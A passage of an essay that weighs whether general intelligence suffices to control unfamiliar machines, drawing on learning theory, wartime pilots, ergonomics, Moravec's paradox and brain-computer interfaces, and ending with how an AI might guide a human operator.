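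Suppose the operator with the ten switches expects the last one to raise the level because every switch on her last hundred panels did. Predicting a new panel from earlier ones is also a learning problem, so if every sequence of panels is equally likely, she can learn nothing about this panel from the others. Evolution doesn't remove the need to assume that some sequences are more likely, because natural selection also fits organisms to past cases.

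So every successful learner starts with a bias that it didn't get from data. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a bias towards short programs, where the learner can use everything it already knows to measure a program's length. The ideal version of this method, a form of *Solomonoff induction*, considers every possible program. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No computer can carry out the ideal method exactly, though they think leading AI systems may roughly approximate it.

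This gives Hassabis some support, because it shows that the idea of a universal learner is coherent. But such a learner can make many more mistakes than a specialist. Suppose a specialist program predicts an aircraft's behaviour perfectly because its code contains 1,000 bits of information about the aircraft that the ideal learner lacks. If the predictions are all yes-or-no, each mistake reduces the learner's disadvantage by at least one bit, so it could make up to roughly 1,000 mistakes before it matched the specialist. It could make those mistakes safely in a simulator or at a water tank, but not while flying the aircraft.

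### One species, many operators

The second premise, that people have controlled a wide range of machines, is true of humanity as a whole. If a thousand people each learned to run 5 of a thousand machines, and between them they covered every machine, the group could run all of them but each person could run only 0.5%. An argument about what a single intelligent agent can do needs evidence about individuals.

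The British test pilot Eric Brown flew 487 types of aircraft, which is still the record. Better evidence of ordinary ability comes from the Air Transport Auxiliary, the civilian organisation that delivered aircraft to British air bases in the Second World War. It sorted aircraft into six classes, such as light single-engined aircraft and four-engined bombers. Once pilots had qualified in a class, they could expect to fly any aircraft in it after reading a few cards of notes, even if they had never seen that type. They delivered more than 300,000 aircraft of about 147 types this way.

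This is close to operating an unfamiliar machine immediately, and the pilots included people who had never flown before the war. But they had trained on other aircraft in the class, and aircraft resemble each other much more than they resemble boilers. Also, not everyone who trains as a pilot succeeds. The US Army Air Forces produced about 193,000 pilots between 1939 and 1945, while about 124,000 other trainees dropped out, failed or died. Some failed for reasons unrelated to controlling an aircraft, but most had already passed medical and mental tests.

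Individuals have also relied on what other people discovered. People have had roughly modern brains for perhaps 300,000 years, and for at least 95% of that time nobody operated anything much more complicated than a boat, a bow or a trap. Their general intelligence was presumably much like ours, but they lacked metal, engines and thousands of years of accumulated technique, so intelligence alone was not enough for any of them to become a pilot in one lifetime.

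This objection may apply less to an AI than to a person. A language model is trained on much of what people have written about machines, although few operators write down everything they know. Developers can also copy a trained model, let each copy practise on a different machine and, in some cases, combine what the copies learned. Humanity's collective record may therefore be a fairer comparison for such a model than the record of one operator.

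### Machines built for their operators

People also chose which machines to build, and how. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls and found that in about half, the pilot had confused one control with another. During the war, their colleague Alphonse Chapanis had found that pilots of some bombers raised the wheels after landing because the lever looked and felt like the one for the wing flaps. He put a small wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever. American regulations still require similar shapes in airliners.

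Engineers abandoned some machines that were too hard to control. In the 1950s the US Army tested the HZ-1 Aerocycle. A soldier stood on a platform above its two rotors and steered by leaning. Its designers hoped soldiers could learn to fly it in 20 minutes, but tests showed it was too difficult for untrained soldiers. The Army gave it up after two crashes in which the rotors apparently struck each other.

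This creates a selection effect. If engineers in two worlds each designed 100 machines, people might be able to control 90 of them in one world and only 20 in the other. If both worlds then scrapped, redesigned or automated the rest, a visitor to either would see people successfully operating every machine that had an operator, and couldn't tell from this whether human control was broad or narrow. The evidence has to come from machines that nobody adapted to people, such as the DC-10 without hydraulics or the bare airframe of the X-29, and people did much worse with those.

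The best reply is that people have also controlled things nobody designed. They have managed fires, steered rafts down rivers and sailed in winds that change without warning. Selection explains part of this record too, since sailors can stay in port during a storm, but it can't explain all of it. Redesigning a machine also takes intelligence, so the objection doesn't count against people's ability as designers.

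Engineers adapted existing machines to human operators, which helps some new kinds of agent and hinders others. An agent with human-like eyes, hands and reaction times should be able to control most of these machines, even if it could control only a small share of possible machines. But an agent that takes several seconds to respond will have trouble with a car or a crane, because engineers left the fast corrections to the human operator.

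### Moravec's paradox

People may owe much of their success with machines to abilities far older than reasoning. In the early 1970s, researchers connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that the results were a shock, as the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, his university had a computer that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the best robot available for moving the pieces was unreliable.

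*Moravec's paradox* is the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than perceiving and moving. Moravec attributes this to evolution, since animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps less than 100,000. He estimates that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he writes that people struggle to process one digit a second with tens of billions of neurons, but calls them "veteran overachievers" at perception and navigation.

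If he is right, the third premise attributes to general intelligence skills that come from something else. A driver judges distance and speed with a visual system shared with other primates, and a stoker knows how hard to throw a shovelful of coal without calculating. An AI could be good at everything people think of as intelligent and still lack these skills. The models that reason well but rarely get a robot arm to put a plate on a stove fit this description.

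However, chimpanzees share most of these skills. They have grasping hands, good eyes and quick reactions, but they don't learn to run boilers, lorries or aircraft. So the evolved skills can't explain the range of machines that people operate, and much of it must come from something else that people have. This seems to be the best argument for a version of the third premise, though people differ from chimpanzees not only in intelligence but also in having language, schools and hands better suited to fine work.

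Animals can be trained to do some of the direct control of machines. In the 1940s the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a simulated bomb by pecking at a picture of the target, with each off-centre peck producing a steering correction. In US Air Force experiments, rhesus monkeys learned to keep a tilting platform level with a joystick. People had to build the apparatus, choose the goal and arrange the rewards. Intelligence may therefore matter less for making each correction than for understanding what a machine is for, learning to operate it from instructions and noticing when something is wrong.

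Not every machine requires evolved skills, either. The network that flew ten different quadrotors was tiny, so making good corrections doesn't always take much computation. But it received each quadrotor's speed and tilt as numbers, whereas the models with the robot arm had to interpret pictures and detect contact. Moravec's argument is strongest for machines that an operator has to run by sight and touch, and much weaker for a boiler with accurate gauges.

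In *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes two agents that would both count as AGI. One is a robot that cares for an old man at home and may have to lift him, making split-second decisions about how to move. The other has no body and plans things such as the world's first dialysis ward, including its layout, machines and staff. If Brooks is right that both would be generally intelligent, at least one kind of general intelligence needs no skill at direct control, since the planner would choose machines for people to operate.

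### Steering unfamiliar bodies

A defender of the argument can reply that human motor skill is general. People steer cranes, excavators and remote-controlled submarines, which move unlike anything humans evolved to control. A load on a 30-metre crane cable takes about 11 seconds to swing back and forth, and operators learn to stop it by moving the top of the cable over the load at the right moment. Starting in 1970, a Soviet crew of five on Earth drove the rover Lunokhod 1 about 10 kilometres across the Moon.

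Some of this learning is very fast. In a study published in 2024, Dani Clode, Tamar Makin and their colleagues let 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96, try an extra robotic thumb. It straps to the side of the hand, and the wearer moves it by pressing down with the big toes. Within a minute, 98% of the visitors had used it to move objects. Their brains were not already adapted to a thumb controlled by the feet, so this is good evidence of immediate control, though the device is slow and stays where the wearer leaves it.

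It is less clear that general intelligence explains the visitors' success. Many of them were young children, whose reasoning is far weaker than an adult's. A well-known demonstration by the American engineer Destin Sandlin raises the same doubt. In 2015 he described riding a bicycle whose front wheel turned left when he turned the handlebars right. He fully understood the change before he got on, but he needed about eight months of short daily practice to ride it. His young son took about two weeks. These are only two people, but for Sandlin, at least, knowing exactly how the bicycle worked was not enough to control it.

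Remote operation can also look more direct than it is. A typical camera drone has a flight computer that keeps it level and adjusts its four motors hundreds of times a second, while the pilot's sticks set only how fast the drone moves, turns and climbs. As in the X-29, engineers have given the human the easiest part of the job. Cranes without automatic damping are better evidence, because the operator has to correct the load's swing.

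### Intelligence without movement

A person who can't move below the neck is as intelligent as before the injury but can't turn a hand wheel, so general intelligence doesn't guarantee direct control. This seems to be a direct counterexample to the claim, but its defenders can fairly exclude agents that have no way to act, and engineers have now built actuators for people with this kind of paralysis.

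In 2013, Jennifer Collinger and colleagues reported on a 52-year-old woman paralysed from the neck down. Surgeons had implanted two small grids of electrodes in the part of her brain that controls movement, and a computer translated the signals into commands for a robotic arm. On the second day of training, she could move the arm freely in three dimensions. After 13 weeks, she could also rotate its wrist and close its hand, and she succeeded in about 92% of reaching tests. In 2025, Matthew Willsey and colleagues described a paralysed man who flew a simulated quadcopter around an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers.

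These cases answer the objection, since restoring a connection to the outside world also restored control. But they don't show that intelligence alone was enough for control. Both implants read signals from the motor cortex, where the machinery for planning movements had survived the paralysis. The patients had kept their skill at control even though their brains had lost the connection to their muscles.

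Damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, is closer to the opposite case. People with such damage can have normal muscles and eyesight, and they may reason nearly as well as before, although many have some mental difficulties. Yet when they reach for a cup, the hand often overshoots and swings from side to side as it gets close, even though they know where the cup is and what they want the hand to do. This is evidence that much of human direct control depends on a system that general intelligence can't easily replace.

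### Borrowing human hands

An agent that can't move anything could still tell a person what to do. On 10 May 2022, the pilot of a Cessna Caravan fell ill over Florida, and a passenger, Darren Harrison, who had no flying experience, took the controls. Robert Morgan, an air traffic controller and flight instructor, had never flown that model, but he used a picture of its instrument panel to guide Harrison by radio. Harrison landed safely at Palm Beach.

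An AI could do what Morgan did, at least with a cooperative person and a view of the instruments. Working through people, it could control nearly every machine that they already operate, without a robot or a special connection for each one. But it would depend on them for the abilities that Moravec's paradox suggests it may lack. Harrison had to pull the aircraft out of a dive before anyone could advise him, and he made the small corrections on the way down himself.

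Harrison was controlling the aircraft himself, under Morgan's supervision. If he had only carried out spoken corrections, and each had taken three seconds to say and follow, the delay limit for simple feedback means they could not have controlled any aircraft whose errors doubled in less than about two seconds. An AI that can direct a person can therefore supervise the control of a wide range of machines, but how fast those machines can be still depends on the person at the controls.
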